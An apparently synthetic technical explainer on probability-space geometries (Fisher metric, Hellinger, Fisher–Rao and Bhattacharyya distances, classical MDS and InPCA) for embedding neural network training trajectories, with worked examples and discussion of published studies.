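# Probability-space geometries for embedding neural network training trajectories

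## A training checkpoint as a point in the space of predictions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs come closer to the correct answers on a set of examples. Researchers usually save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints. One way to study training is to ignore the weights and record what each checkpoint predicts on a fixed list of inputs. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the predictions are probabilities, so each checkpoint corresponds to a probability distribution and a training run traces a path through a space of distributions.

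The approach uses ideas from information geometry, the branch of statistics that treats families of probability distributions as curved spaces with distances in them. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) applied it to thousands of differently configured image classifiers and reported, in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, that the classifiers train along nearly the same low-dimensional surface. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what the points are, what the distance between them means, and how a space of several hundred thousand dimensions is drawn in two or three.

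### From class probabilities to one joint distribution

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class. Its last step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their sum, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. For a photograph of a cat, a half-trained network might return 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and small probabilities for the other classes. With C classes, only C − 1 of the probabilities can vary freely, because the last one follows from the others.

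Now fix N inputs, the probe set, and record the network's probabilities on every one of them. Mao and colleagues combine these N small distributions into a single large one, which gives a probability to every possible way of labelling all N inputs at once:

P(y₁, …, y_N) = p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_N(y_N)

Here pₙ(yₙ) is the probability that the network gives to label yₙ on input n. If it gives 0.7 to "cat" on one image and 0.5 to "ship" on another, the pair of labels "cat, ship" has probability 0.35.

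Specifying an arbitrary distribution over label sequences takes C^N − 1 numbers, which is too many to store for any realistic N. The product form needs only N(C − 1). CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in 10 categories, has 50,000 training images, so a checkpoint's predictions on them form a point in a space of 50,000 × 9 = 450,000 dimensions. Its 10,000 test images give a different space, with 90,000 dimensions. For ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, Mao and colleagues used 50,000 of the training images, which gives almost 50 million dimensions. They call such a space the prediction space. Any network that classifies the same images using the same set of classes can be represented as a point in this space, regardless of its design or training procedure.

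The product form assumes that the inputs are fixed, so the distribution describes only the labels, not how likely each image is to occur. It also assumes that the labels are independent given the weights, so for a known network, learning the true label of one image does not change the prediction for the next. Mao and colleagues point out that this independence disappears if one averages over uncertainty about the weights, since a surprising label would then be evidence about which weights are right. Each prediction must also depend only on its own input, not on the rest of the probe set. The training images need not be independent of one another.

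For an ordinary classifier these conditions hold almost by construction, because the network processes each image separately. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals, is an exception during training, when it uses averages over the images in each batch. At evaluation it uses stored averages, so the prediction for one image again does not depend on the others.

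Using a finite probe set also makes the geometry computable. Information geometry normally deals with distributions over every possible input, which is an infinite-dimensional setting. In *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the earlier work, Mao (2025) writes that the finite setting makes it possible to calculate shortest paths, projections and distances between whole trajectories. However, the geometry does not capture a network's behaviour on any other inputs, so two networks that agree on the probe set occupy the same point, however much they differ elsewhere.

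### Why weights do not serve for comparison

The list of weights, though a more obvious choice of point, does not work across architectures (the layouts of a network's layers and connections). Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Mao and colleagues, a small residual network has 0.3 million weights and a large one has 43.9 million, so one list cannot be subtracted from the other. Mao writes that networks with distinct architectures "cannot be compared with each other" in a framework built on weights.

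Even two networks with the same architecture can compute the same function with different weights. A hidden unit is an intermediate element that receives numbers through its incoming weights and passes a result on through its outgoing weights. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's list of weights but not the function it computes. A layer of 1,024 hidden units, such as the first one in the fully connected networks of that study, has 1,024 factorial possible orderings. These orderings are separate points in weight space, some very far apart, but they all give identical predictions.

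A much smaller model shows the same effect. In *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021) add two decaying exponentials, with decay rates θ₁ and θ₂, and evaluate the sum at three times. The parameter settings (1, 5) and (5, 1) give the same three numbers. As the rates vary over all allowed values, the predictions form a curved two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space, folded along the line where the rates are equal. Quinn and colleagues call such a surface the model manifold. It contains everything the model can predict, and no parameter setting reaches the rest of the prediction space.

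Mao and colleagues note that a set of networks could lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of weight space while their predictions do not lie in a similarly simple part of prediction space, because the effect of a small weight change on predictions varies across weight space. Predictions can also have this simple structure when the weights do not, because of symmetries such as swapping hidden units.

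### Ignorance, truth and the distance between neighbours

Two points in prediction space serve as landmarks. Ignorance, P₀, gives each of the C classes probability 1/C on every input, which is 1/10 for CIFAR-10. Truth, P∗, gives the correct label probability 1 on every input.

A freshly initialised network usually starts near P₀, since small random weights produce nearly equal scores for all classes. But Mao and colleagues found that a randomly initialised ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, could start as far from ignorance as 0.91 times the distance from ignorance to truth. They traced this to batch normalisation, whose stored averages start at default values that do not match the network's signals and so produce extreme outputs. Passing a few batches of images through the network before training brings it near P₀. Their ImageNet runs predate this correction, and they left the initial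 checkpoint out of those plots.

At the other end, training can approach P∗ but never reach it, because a softmax with finite scores does not return exactly 0 or 1. A network that gives probability 0.6 to the correct class on every image makes no classification errors but is still well short of P∗.

To say how far apart two points are, information geometry begins with points that are very close together and asks how easily data could tell them apart. If a few observations would reveal which of two distributions produced them, the two count as distant. If it would take millions, they count as near. The Fisher information metric expresses this as a squared length:

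ds² = Σ (dp(y))² / p(y)

The sum runs over all outcomes y, and dp(y) is the small change in the probability of y between neighbouring distributions. Quinn and colleagues write the same quantity in terms of a model's parameters and describe it as distance in units of standard deviations.

For example, moving a coin's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.501 gives ds² = 0.000001/0.5 + 0.000001/0.5, so ds is 0.002. Moving it from 0.01 to 0.011 changes the probability by the same amount, but ds is about 0.010, five times as long. The difference equals one standard deviation of the observed frequency after 1/ds² tosses, which is 250,000 for the fair coin and about 9,900 for the biased one. A small change in the probability of a rare outcome is easier to detect than an equal change for a common one, and dividing by p(y) makes the distance reflect this. The squared length for a checkpoint's joint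 distribution is the sum of the squared lengths for the separate inputs.

Mao cites the standard result that, up to an overall scale, the Fisher metric is the only metric that stays the same when one recodes the outcomes without losing information. This result determines only the distance between neighbouring distributions. For distributions that lie far apart, Quinn and colleagues list several measures, including the Hellinger, Bhattacharyya and symmetrised Kullback–Leibler distances. These all agree with the Fisher metric at close range up to a constant factor, but they can differ a great deal over long distances, such as the one a training run covers from ignorance to truth.

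### From a table of distances to a picture

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most familiar way to plot high-dimensional data. It takes each point's coordinates and subtracts their average across all points, to centre the points on zero. It then finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. A plot shows the first two or three directions, and the explained variance is the share of the total variance that they account for.

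Mao and colleagues ran this kind of check on the weights of networks with the same configuration but different random starting weights. A few components were not enough, and the variance explained by the top few fell in proportion to the number of distinct starts. Each run therefore moves through weight space in its own directions, which is another reason to look at predictions.

Ordinary PCA measures straight-line distance between lists of coordinates. Classical multidimensional scaling (MDS) needs only a table of the distances between every pair of points, so the user can choose how to define distance. Mardia and Riley (2021), in *The Classical Multidimensional Scaling Revisited*, work out the algebra of classical MDS for small cases, including points on a straight line. For example, three checkpoints A, B and C might lie on a line in that order, with 3 units between A and B and 6 between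 B and C.

| Distance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The procedure squares every distance and multiplies the result by −1/2. The entries become −4.5 for A and B, −18 for B and C, and −40.5 for A and C, with zeros on the diagonal. The row means are −15 for A, −7.5 for B and −19.5 for C, and the mean of the whole table is −14.

Double centring comes next. From each entry it subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and then it adds back the overall mean. For A and B this gives −4.5 + 15 + 7.5 − 14 = 4. The complete result is:

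| Centred | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | −20 |
| B | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| C | −20 | −5 | 25 |

Every entry is now the product of two points' positions, measured from the average point. A is at −4, B at −1 and C at 5, so the entry for A and C is −4 × 5. This works in general for straight-line distances, because the squared distance between two points is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their inner product (the sum of the products of their coordinates), and double centring removes the squared lengths.

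The last step recovers the positions by eigen-decomposition. An eigenvector of the table is a list of numbers that multiplication by the table, as a matrix, only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Mardia and Riley show that points on a line give exactly one nonzero eigenvalue, and that for three points it equals the sum of the three squared distances divided by 3, which here is (9 + 36 + 81)/3 = 42. The matching eigenvector, scaled to length 1, is (−4, −1, 5)/√42. Multiplying it by the square root of the eigenvalue gives the coordinates −4, −1 and 5, which reproduce all three original distances. The calculation uses only the table, so it would be the same even if each checkpoint had 450,000 coordinates.

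If the path bends, a second eigenvalue appears. Shorten the distance from A to C to 8, leaving the other two alone, and Mardia and Riley's formula gives eigenvalues of about 34.0 and 2.3. The points now form a thin triangle, and a drawing with a single axis would keep 94% of the total. When there are many points and many positive eigenvalues, keeping the largest few gives the closest possible match to the centred table for that number of axes, in the sense of least squared error, as the lecture notes *6.1 Classical MDS* explain. (Lengthen the distance from A to C to 10 instead, so that the direct route is longer than the detour through B, and one eigenvalue turns negative, which no arrangement of points in ordinary space can reproduce.)

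The same notes show that classical MDS on straight-line distances gives exactly the same coordinates as PCA. They also give an example of five points, four at the corners of a square and one at its centre, for which the two non-zero eigenvalues are equal. Two runs of the same software produced pictures of these points with the correct distances but different rotations. A plot of training paths should likewise be read by the distances between points, because moving left or up has no meaning until someone compares that axis with a known quantity such as the training error.

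Anyone who draws training this way has to choose a probe set, a distance and an embedding method. The probe set determines which differences between networks can be seen. Training images and test images define separate spaces, and the same checkpoints can lie closer together in one than in the other. The distance determines how much each difference counts, for instance whether a change from 0.01 to 0.001 in the probability of a wrong class is negligible or large. The embedding method determines which distances the drawing preserves. Classical MDS mainly preserves the large ones, and so the overall layout. t-SNE and UMAP approximately preserve the distances between near neighbours but, as Mao and colleagues caution, distort the global geometry.

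## Euclidean distance on probabilities and on their square roots

The simplest distance between two checkpoints treats their probabilities as ordinary coordinates. For each input, it takes the difference between the two networks' probabilities for every class, squares the differences and adds them up. It then averages these sums over the probe set:

D(P, Q) = (1/N) Σₙ Σ_c (pₙ(c) − qₙ(c))²

Here pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) are the probabilities that networks P and Q give to class c on input n. Mao and colleagues computed this distance for their classifiers to compare ordinary PCA with their own method. The formula works even when probabilities are exactly 0, and one input can contribute at most 2, which happens when each network is certain of a different class. If Q is truth, the result is the Brier score, a common measure of the quality of probability forecasts.

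### Equal changes in probability are not equally detectable

As the coin example showed, the Fisher metric counts a change in probability as longer when one outcome is rare. Euclidean distance makes no such allowance. If the correct one of two classes goes from probability p to p + dp, the squared Euclidean distance is 2(dp)² whatever the value of p, whereas the Fisher metric gives

ds² = (dp)² / (p(1 − p))

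A change of 0.01 in p has a Euclidean length of 0.014 everywhere, but a Fisher length of 0.02 at p = 0.5 and about 0.10 at p = 0.99.

The difference matters most late in training, when a network already gives most training images a high probability of the correct class. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the probability of a wrong label by a factor of ten. Euclidean distance on probabilities gives this step the same length as a move from 0.5 to 0.509, although its Fisher length is more than seven times greater. Plain probabilities may be adequate coordinates for measuring absolute errors in probability, but they are the wrong ones for measuring how easily two networks could be told apart from data. In *Visualizing theory space*, Quinn, De Bernardis and colleagues (2017) likewise note that, for models in physics, using the probabilities themselves as coordinates distorts the local distances between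 predictions.

### Square roots put each prediction on a sphere

Replacing each probability p(c) with its square root, z(c) = √p(c), removes the problem. The probabilities add up to 1, so the squares of the new coordinates do too, and every prediction therefore lies on a sphere of radius 1. Square roots are never negative, so predictions occupy only the part of the sphere where all coordinates are positive or zero. With three classes, this is one eighth of an ordinary sphere.

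To see what happens to distances, write p = z². A small change then satisfies dp = 2z dz, and so

(dp)²/p = 4z²(dz)²/z² = 4(dz)²

Summing over the classes gives ds² = 4 Σ (dz)², so the Fisher metric is 4 times ordinary squared length in z, with no division by p. For example, with two classes, when the probability of the correct class rises from 0.98 to 0.99, its square root barely changes, from 0.990 to 0.995. The square root of the other probability falls from 0.141 to 0.100, which accounts for nearly all of the distance.

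For two predictions that lie further apart, the straight-line distance between their square-root vectors is the Hellinger distance. Its square is

Σ (√p(c) − √q(c))² = 1 + 1 − 2 Σ √p(c)√q(c) = 2(1 − BC)

BC stands for the Bhattacharyya coefficient, the sum over classes of √p(c)√q(c). It equals 1 for identical predictions and 0 for predictions with no class in common. It is the cosine of the angle between the two square-root vectors.

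Authors scale the Hellinger distance differently. In physics, Quinn and colleagues use 2√p instead of √p, which doubles the radius of the sphere and absorbs the factor of 4, so that short straight-line distances equal Fisher lengths. The squared distance is then 8(1 − BC), the form they gave in 2017, and it reaches its maximum of 8 when the predictions do not overlap.

The later paper *Visualizing probabilistic models* (Quinn, Clement and colleagues, 2019) prints this formula as 8(1 − BC)², with the bracket squared. This must be a misprint. For neighbouring predictions, 1 − BC is about ds²/8, so 8(1 − BC) reproduces the Fisher metric, whereas the squared version would shrink as the fourth power of the separation. A later formula in the same paper also requires the unsquared version. Both versions have a maximum of 8, so checking the maximum does not reveal the error. The rest of this section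 uses the 2√p scaling unless it says otherwise.

### The shortest path follows a great circle

A straight line between two points on a sphere passes through the inside, where the squared coordinates no longer add up to 1. The shortest path through valid predictions has to stay on the surface. Teoh, Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing probabilistic models in Minkowski space with intensive symmetrized Kullback-Leibler embedding*, derive its length by adding up Fisher lengths along a path and substituting p = z². The sum becomes twice the ordinary length of a curve on the unit sphere, and the shortest such curve is an arc of a great circle, like the route of a long-distance flight. This gives the Fisher–Rao distance:

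d(p, q) = 2 arccos(BC)

The Fisher–Rao distance is twice the angle between the two square-root vectors (*The Fisher-Rao Loss for Learning under Label Noise*, 2022). It has a closed form for only a few families of distributions, including distributions over a finite set of classes. *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher-Rao Distance* (2023) obtains the geodesics for this family through the same 2√p map.

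With θ = arccos(BC), the point a fraction λ of the way along the path is

√p_λ = [sin((1 − λ)θ) √p + sin(λθ) √q] / sin θ

For a single image with ten classes, BC between ignorance and truth is √(1/10), or 0.316, so the angle is 1.249 radians and the distance is 2.498. Halfway along the path from ignorance to truth, the correct class has probability 0.658 and each of the other nine has 0.038. An equal mixture of ignorance and truth gives the correct class probability 0.55 and lies only 41% of the way along the same path.

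The table compares the three distances for an input with two classes.

| Change in the correct class | Euclidean distance on probabilities | Hellinger distance (2√p) | Fisher–Rao distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.707 | 1.531 | 1.571 |
| 0.00 to 1.00 | 1.414 | 2.828 | 3.142 |

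A straight line is never longer than the arc between the same points, so the Hellinger distance is a lower bound on the Fisher–Rao distance. *Approximation and bounding techniques for the Fisher-Rao distances between parametric statistical models* (2024) uses it as one. For one input, the bound is close because the arc is at most π/√8 times as long as the straight line, or about 11% longer. It reaches that ratio only when the predictions have no overlap.

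Mixing two predictions in gradually changing proportions traces a straight line in probability space. *How Inefficient Is Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) proves that, under the Fisher metric, this line is at most about 11% longer than the shortest path, and that the two coincide when there are only two classes. The difference approaches 11% when both predictions put almost all their probability on the same class but favour different rare classes with the small remainder. So for a single input, the problem with Euclidean distance is how it measures steps along the line.

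### Many inputs, many spheres

A checkpoint makes N predictions, so its square-root vectors lie on N separate spheres. The squared Fisher lengths of the separate inputs add up. By Pythagoras's theorem, the Fisher–Rao distance between two checkpoints, through distributions that keep the product form, is therefore

d(P, Q) = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²)

where dₙ = 2 arccos(BCₙ) is the distance for input n. Along the shortest path, every prediction moves at the same time, each on its own great circle and each at a constant speed. From ignorance to truth on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the distance is 2.498 × √50,000, or about 559.

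Mao and colleagues instead average the angle over inputs. Their geodesic distance, (1/N) Σ arccos(BCₙ), is 1.249 for the same pair. Omitting the factor of 2 only changes the scale, but summing angles instead of their squares changes the geometry. Suppose one network learns all 50,000 images together, while another learns them one at a time, and each prediction follows its great circle from ignorance to truth. With the average angle, the two paths are equally long. With the Pythagorean formula, the second network's path is √50,000, or about 224, times as long as the first's. Mao and colleagues list the average angle among the distances that respect the Fisher metric. This is true for each input separately, but the average over several inputs is not the Fisher length of the joint distribution. In practice, the average angle has the advantage of giving equal weight to images that a network learns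 early and images that it learns late.

### Why the joint Hellinger distance saturates

The Hellinger distance can also compare two checkpoints in one step, by treating each as a single distribution over all C^N ways of labelling the probe set. Both joint distributions are products, so their coefficient is the product of the coefficients for the separate inputs:

BC(P, Q) = BC₁ × BC₂ × … × BC_N

The joint coefficient is a product over images, so with tens of thousands of images it can be very close to 0 even when two networks make very similar predictions. For example, two networks that assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.545 to the same class on a two-class input have a coefficient of about 0.999. If the coefficient is 0.999 on each of 50,000 images, the joint coefficient is 0.999^50,000, or about e^−50, and the joint Hellinger distance is practically at its maximum.

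| Coefficient on each image | Joint coefficient, 50,000 images | Joint Hellinger distance (maximum 2.828) | Squared Hellinger distance averaged over images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.61 | 1.774 | 0.00008 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0067 | 2.819 | 0.0008 |
| 0.999 | 2 × 10^−22 | 2.828 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 6 × 10^−219 | 2.828 | 0.08 |
| 0.316 (ignorance to truth) | 10^−25,000 | 2.828 | 5.47 |

Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it would store the same joint distance for the last three rows. Two nearly identical networks would be as far apart as ignorance and truth. The joint distance can rank pairs only when 1 − BC on a typical image is around 1/N or smaller. For 50,000 images, this means differences such as a probability of 0.5 against 0.506.

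The joint distance is statistically sound. Someone who saw 50,000 labels drawn from one of the two similar networks could tell almost without error which network produced them, so the distance between the two is already near its maximum. It can therefore barely increase for pairs that are even easier to tell apart.

The Fisher–Rao distance has the same problem if one treats the whole joint distribution as a point on a single sphere. No distance on that sphere can exceed π, although the path from ignorance to truth through product distributions has a length of 559. The shortest path on the sphere leaves the product distributions. Its midpoint is essentially an even bet between all 50,000 labels being correct and all of them being random guesses, and no classifier that treats images separately can make such a prediction. Every half-trained checkpoint is almost orthogonal to both ignorance and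 truth, and Mao and colleagues report that, as a result, points along a trajectory jump abruptly from one to the other.

### Wrapping around the sphere in the Ising model

The Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, shows the same effect in a system small enough to draw. It is a square grid of spins, each pointing up or down. A coupling strength controls how strongly neighbouring spins tend to align, and an external field pushes all the spins in one direction. These two parameters determine the probability of every pattern of spins. A 2×2 grid has 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and a 4×4 grid has 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

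In the 2019 paper, Quinn and colleagues sampled 12,000 combinations of field and coupling. They spread the samples according to Fisher distance, applied the 2√p map and plotted the first three principal components. Because there are two parameters, the predictions form a two-dimensional surface. This surface was fairly open for the 2×2 grid, but for the 4×4 grid it began to wrap around the sphere and its points became more nearly equidistant.

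They then kept the small grid and drew four independent samples from it, which they call replicas. Four replicas of the 2×2 grid also have 2¹⁶ possible outcomes, and the surface wrapped in much the same way. The joint coefficient for the replicas is the coefficient for one replica raised to the power of the number of replicas. This is the same calculation as for images, but simpler because every replica has the same distribution, whereas a classifier's predictions differ from image to image.

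In the 2017 preprint, Quinn and colleagues took this much further. They used a three-parameter version of the model and replicated the 2×2 grid 512² times, which gives as many spins as a 1,024×1,024 grid. Small changes in the parameters then led to predictions 90 degrees apart on the sphere, and the plot no longer showed the shape of the surface. The researchers found the same problem in a standard cosmological model's predictions for the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. For most pairs of parameter settings, the predictions were nearly √8 apart, the largest distance possible.

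Teoh and colleagues explain why a surface has to wrap. For example, sliding the centre of a bell curve of fixed width σ along a line by 100σ traces a path with a Fisher length of 100. No two points on the sphere are more than π apart along a great circle, so a long path has to curl up by turning into new dimensions, and a flat projection shows it as a tangle at best.

Their argument also implies that a Hellinger embedding needs about M − 1 directions to separate M predictions that barely overlap. Classical MDS gives the same number, because if all M points are √8 apart, double centring produces M − 1 equal eigenvalues, and no axis is more informative than another. With 1,000 such checkpoints, a three-dimensional plot would keep 3/999, or 0.3%, of the sum of the eigenvalues. A researcher who used the joint Hellinger distance could therefore conclude that training explores hundreds of dimensions,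 even if all the checkpoints lay along a single smooth curve.

### Averaging over inputs prevents the collapse

The last column of the table of coefficients shows a remedy that keeps the Hellinger distance. Instead of multiplying the coefficients and then computing one distance, it computes a squared distance for each image and averages the results:

D_H(P, Q) = (1/N) Σₙ 8(1 − BCₙ)

A coefficient of 0.999 on every image now gives 0.008, and 0.99 gives 0.08. The value reaches its maximum of 8 only if the two networks' predictions do not overlap on any image. Adding more images of the same kind does not change the value.

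This average, D_H, is the squared Euclidean distance between two long vectors, one for each checkpoint, so PCA works on them directly and the eigenvalues cannot be negative. Each vector is made by joining the checkpoint's N square-root vectors and multiplying the result by 2/√N, which gives 500,000 entries for the CIFAR-10 training set. For neighbouring checkpoints, D_H equals the squared Fisher length of the joint distribution divided by N, so it keeps the local geometry that Euclidean distance between the probabilities loses.

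Plain Euclidean distance needs averaging too, because its joint version has the opposite problem and would put nearly all checkpoints at almost zero distance from one another. The squared length of ignorance's joint probability vector is 10^−50,000, and even for a network that gives the correct class probability 0.99 on every image, it is only about e^−1000.

The rule for combining inputs has such a large effect that it can distort comparisons between distances. Mao and colleagues contrast the joint Hellinger distance, which saturates, with the Bhattacharyya distance, which averages minus the logarithm of the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) over inputs. They attribute the better behaviour of the Bhattacharyya distance to the logarithm. But the logarithm makes very little difference when predictions are similar. At a BC of 0.99, −log BC is 0.01005 and 1 − BC is 0.01. Averaging 1 − BC over the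 images would have been enough to avoid the saturation.

The averaged Hellinger distance has a ceiling on each input, unlike a logarithmic distance, so it barely separates bad predictions from much worse ones. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, its squared distance from the truth on that image is 7.2. Lowering the probability to one in a million raises the squared distance only to 7.992.

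### Fitting a language model's outputs on the sphere

The choice of coordinates also affects the average of several predictions. As Mao and colleagues tabulate, the plain mean of the probabilities minimizes the total squared Euclidean distance to the predictions. The Hellinger mean, which minimizes the total squared Hellinger distance, is found by averaging the square roots of the probabilities, rescaling the result to lie on the sphere and squaring each entry. If two networks give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, the plain mean is 0.745 and the Hellinger mean is about 0.816. The Hellinger mean is also the midpoint of the great-circle arc between the two predictions.

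Both kinds of averaging appear in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), which studies Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. The paper examines one finished model, so the points in its space are answers to different questions, not stages of training. One task asks which day of the week falls a given number of days after another. The researchers reduced the model's output to eight probabilities, one for each day of the week and one for everything else. They took the plain mean over all questions with the same answer, then applied the square-root map to the seven resulting means.

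The researchers then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven points. They fitted it in a plane that touches the sphere near the middle of the points, then carried it back to the sphere along great circles. A curve fitted directly to the coordinates would leave the sphere between the points, so its squared coordinates would no longer add up to 1. The weekdays lay in order around a loop, because the model put most of the probability on the right day and most of the remainder on its neighbours. To measure distance along the curve, they divided it into many short steps and added up the Hellinger distances. Over short steps these agree with the Fisher metric up to a constant factor, so the total approximates the Fisher length of the curve.

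Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce an answer. They repeated the procedure with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages, and compared distances in the activations with distances along the output curve. They also steered the model from one answer to another by replacing its activations step by step, following either the activation curve or a straight line. For each path, they summed the Bhattacharyya distances between the resulting outputs and the output curve.

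| Task | Correlation with output distances: along activation curve | Correlation with output distances: straight line | Straying of outputs: along activation curve | Straying of outputs: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Distances along the activation curve match the output distances better in every task, most clearly for ages. These correlations compare two ways of measuring distance in the activations while the output geometry stays the same, so they do not test whether square roots describe the outputs better than plain probabilities. Saturation does not arise either, because the weekday task has only eight outcomes and there is no product over thousands of inputs.

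In the steering experiments, the researchers changed only the 64 leading components of the activations along the curve and left the rest at the values the question produced. Along the straight line, they replaced the activations entirely. Some of the extra straying may come from this difference rather than from the shape of the path.

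## Bhattacharyya distance and intensive PCA

Averaging the squared Hellinger distance over inputs stops it from saturating, but each input's contribution is still bounded. The Bhattacharyya distance is unbounded because it takes the logarithm of the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC). Quinn and colleagues derived it by reducing the number of replicas, which had spoiled their plots of the Ising model. They then used it to build an embedding called intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), which follows the steps of classical MDS but keeps the negative eigenvalues.

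### From many copies to none

Take two distributions with coefficient BC, and draw r independent copies from each. The coefficient for the copies is BC^r, so the squared Hellinger distance is 8(1 − BC^r). Dividing by r gives the squared distance per copy:

d²(r) = 8(1 − BC^r) / r

Physicists call a quantity extensive if it grows with the size of a system, as energy does, and intensive if it does not, as with temperature. In the 2017 preprint, Quinn and colleagues looked for an intensive distance, one that measures information per data point instead of total information. Adding copies had made the saturation worse, so they went the other way and let r shrink to zero. Nobody can draw a fraction of a sample, but the formula accepts any positive r. For small r, BC^r = e^(r log BC) is close to 1 + r log BC, where log is the natural logarithm, and so

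d² = −8 log BC

The table follows a pair of distributions that overlap a lot and a pair that overlap little.

| Copies r | Squared distance per copy, BC = 0.9 | Squared distance per copy, BC = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.521 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 7.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.838 | 16.454 |
| Limit at 0 | 0.843 | 18.421 |

With 100 copies the two pairs are equally far apart. In the limit, one is 22 times as far apart as the other. (The 2019 paper at one point prints the limit with the number of copies going to infinity. This is a slip, since the distance per copy would then be zero for every pair.)

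The step to zero copies is the replica trick, which physicists use to study disordered magnets. Quinn and colleagues caution that its applicability is not mathematically well understood. The distance does not depend on the trick, because −log BC is a measure Bhattacharyya introduced in the 1940s, and its properties can be checked directly. For neighbouring distributions, BC is about 1 − ds²/8, so −8 log BC equals the squared Fisher length ds². For two bell curves of the same width σ whose centres are Δ apart, −8 log BC is exactly (Δ/σ)². The path of the sliding bell curve, which had to curve around on the Hellinger sphere, therefore becomes a straight line 100 units long.

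In the 2019 Ising plots of Quinn and colleagues, points that bunch together when the number of copies is large spread into a two-dimensional sheet as the number of copies goes to zero. In the 2017 preprint, the distances for the cosmological model are spread over a wide range instead of concentrated near √8.

The new squared distance is −8 log(1 − d²/8), where d is the Hellinger distance, so the logarithm adds no information and both distances rank pairs of distributions in the same order. The logarithm spreads out the values that are crowded near the Hellinger distance's maximum. If all pairs had exactly the same Bhattacharyya coefficient, the distributions would be equally far apart under both distances, and neither could produce a useful low-dimensional plot.

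### The logarithm turns a product into an average

A classifier's predictions on different images are not identical copies, but the logarithm deals with them in the same way. The joint coefficient is a product over the N images of the probe set, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Mao and colleagues divide this sum by N:

d_B(P, Q) = −(1/N) log(BC₁ × BC₂ × … × BC_N) = −(1/N) Σₙ log BCₙ

The joint coefficient is defined as a sum over all C^N labellings of the probe set, but it factorises because each joint probability is a product over images. With two images and two classes, the four terms a₁a₂ + a₁b₂ + b₁a₂ + b₁b₂ equal (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂), where aᵢ and bᵢ are the terms for image i's two classes. Computing the coefficient therefore takes only N sums of C terms each. Joint coefficients of 2 × 10^−22 and 10^−25,000, which gave the same joint Hellinger distance, give Bhattacharyya distances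 of 0.001 and 1.151.

Mao and colleagues omit the factor of 8, so their distance between neighbouring checkpoints is one eighth of the squared Fisher length per image. Compared with Quinn and colleagues' scale, this divides all distances and eigenvalues by 8 and plotted coordinates by √8, but doesn't change the shape of the plot. The rest of this section also omits the factor. On either scale, the Bhattacharyya distance behaves like a squared length, despite its name.

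On each image, the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) between a checkpoint and truth is the square root of p, the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so −log BC is −½ log p. Averaged over images, the distance from the checkpoint to truth is therefore half the cross-entropy loss, which training usually minimises. For ignorance with ten classes, this distance is ½ log 10, or 1.151. Lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.01 to one in a million raises the distance on that image from 2.30 to 6.91, whereas the squared Hellinger distance hardly changes.

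A drawback of having no upper bound is that the distance between two checkpoints is infinite if their predictions for just one image have no overlap. This cannot happen between two networks with softmax outputs, but it does happen between two "truths" that label the same image differently.

The order of averaging and taking logarithms also matters. In their 2021 review, Quinn and colleagues instead proposed forming one distribution by joining a network's predictions for all N images and dividing by N. The coefficient between two networks is then the average of the per-image coefficients, and the logarithm comes after the averaging. Suppose two networks agree perfectly on 99 images and have a coefficient of 10^−6 on the hundredth. Averaging the logarithms, as Mao and colleagues do, gives a distance of 0.138, while taking the logarithm of the average gives 0.010. Mao and colleagues' version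 is therefore far more sensitive to a few images on which two networks confidently disagree.

### The InPCA algorithm

For m checkpoints, InPCA has four steps:

1. Compute the m × m table D of Bhattacharyya distances between all pairs.
2. Double-centre it: W = −LDL/2, where L is the identity matrix with 1/m subtracted from every entry.
3. Find the eigenvalues Λₖ and unit eigenvectors Uₖ of W, and sort them by absolute size.
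4. Give checkpoint u the coordinate X_uk = √|Λₖ| U_uk on axis k.

Classical MDS squares the distances before centring them, but InPCA skips the squaring because the entries of D already serve as squared lengths. Sorting the eigenvalues by absolute value puts large negative ones near the top of the list instead of at the end.

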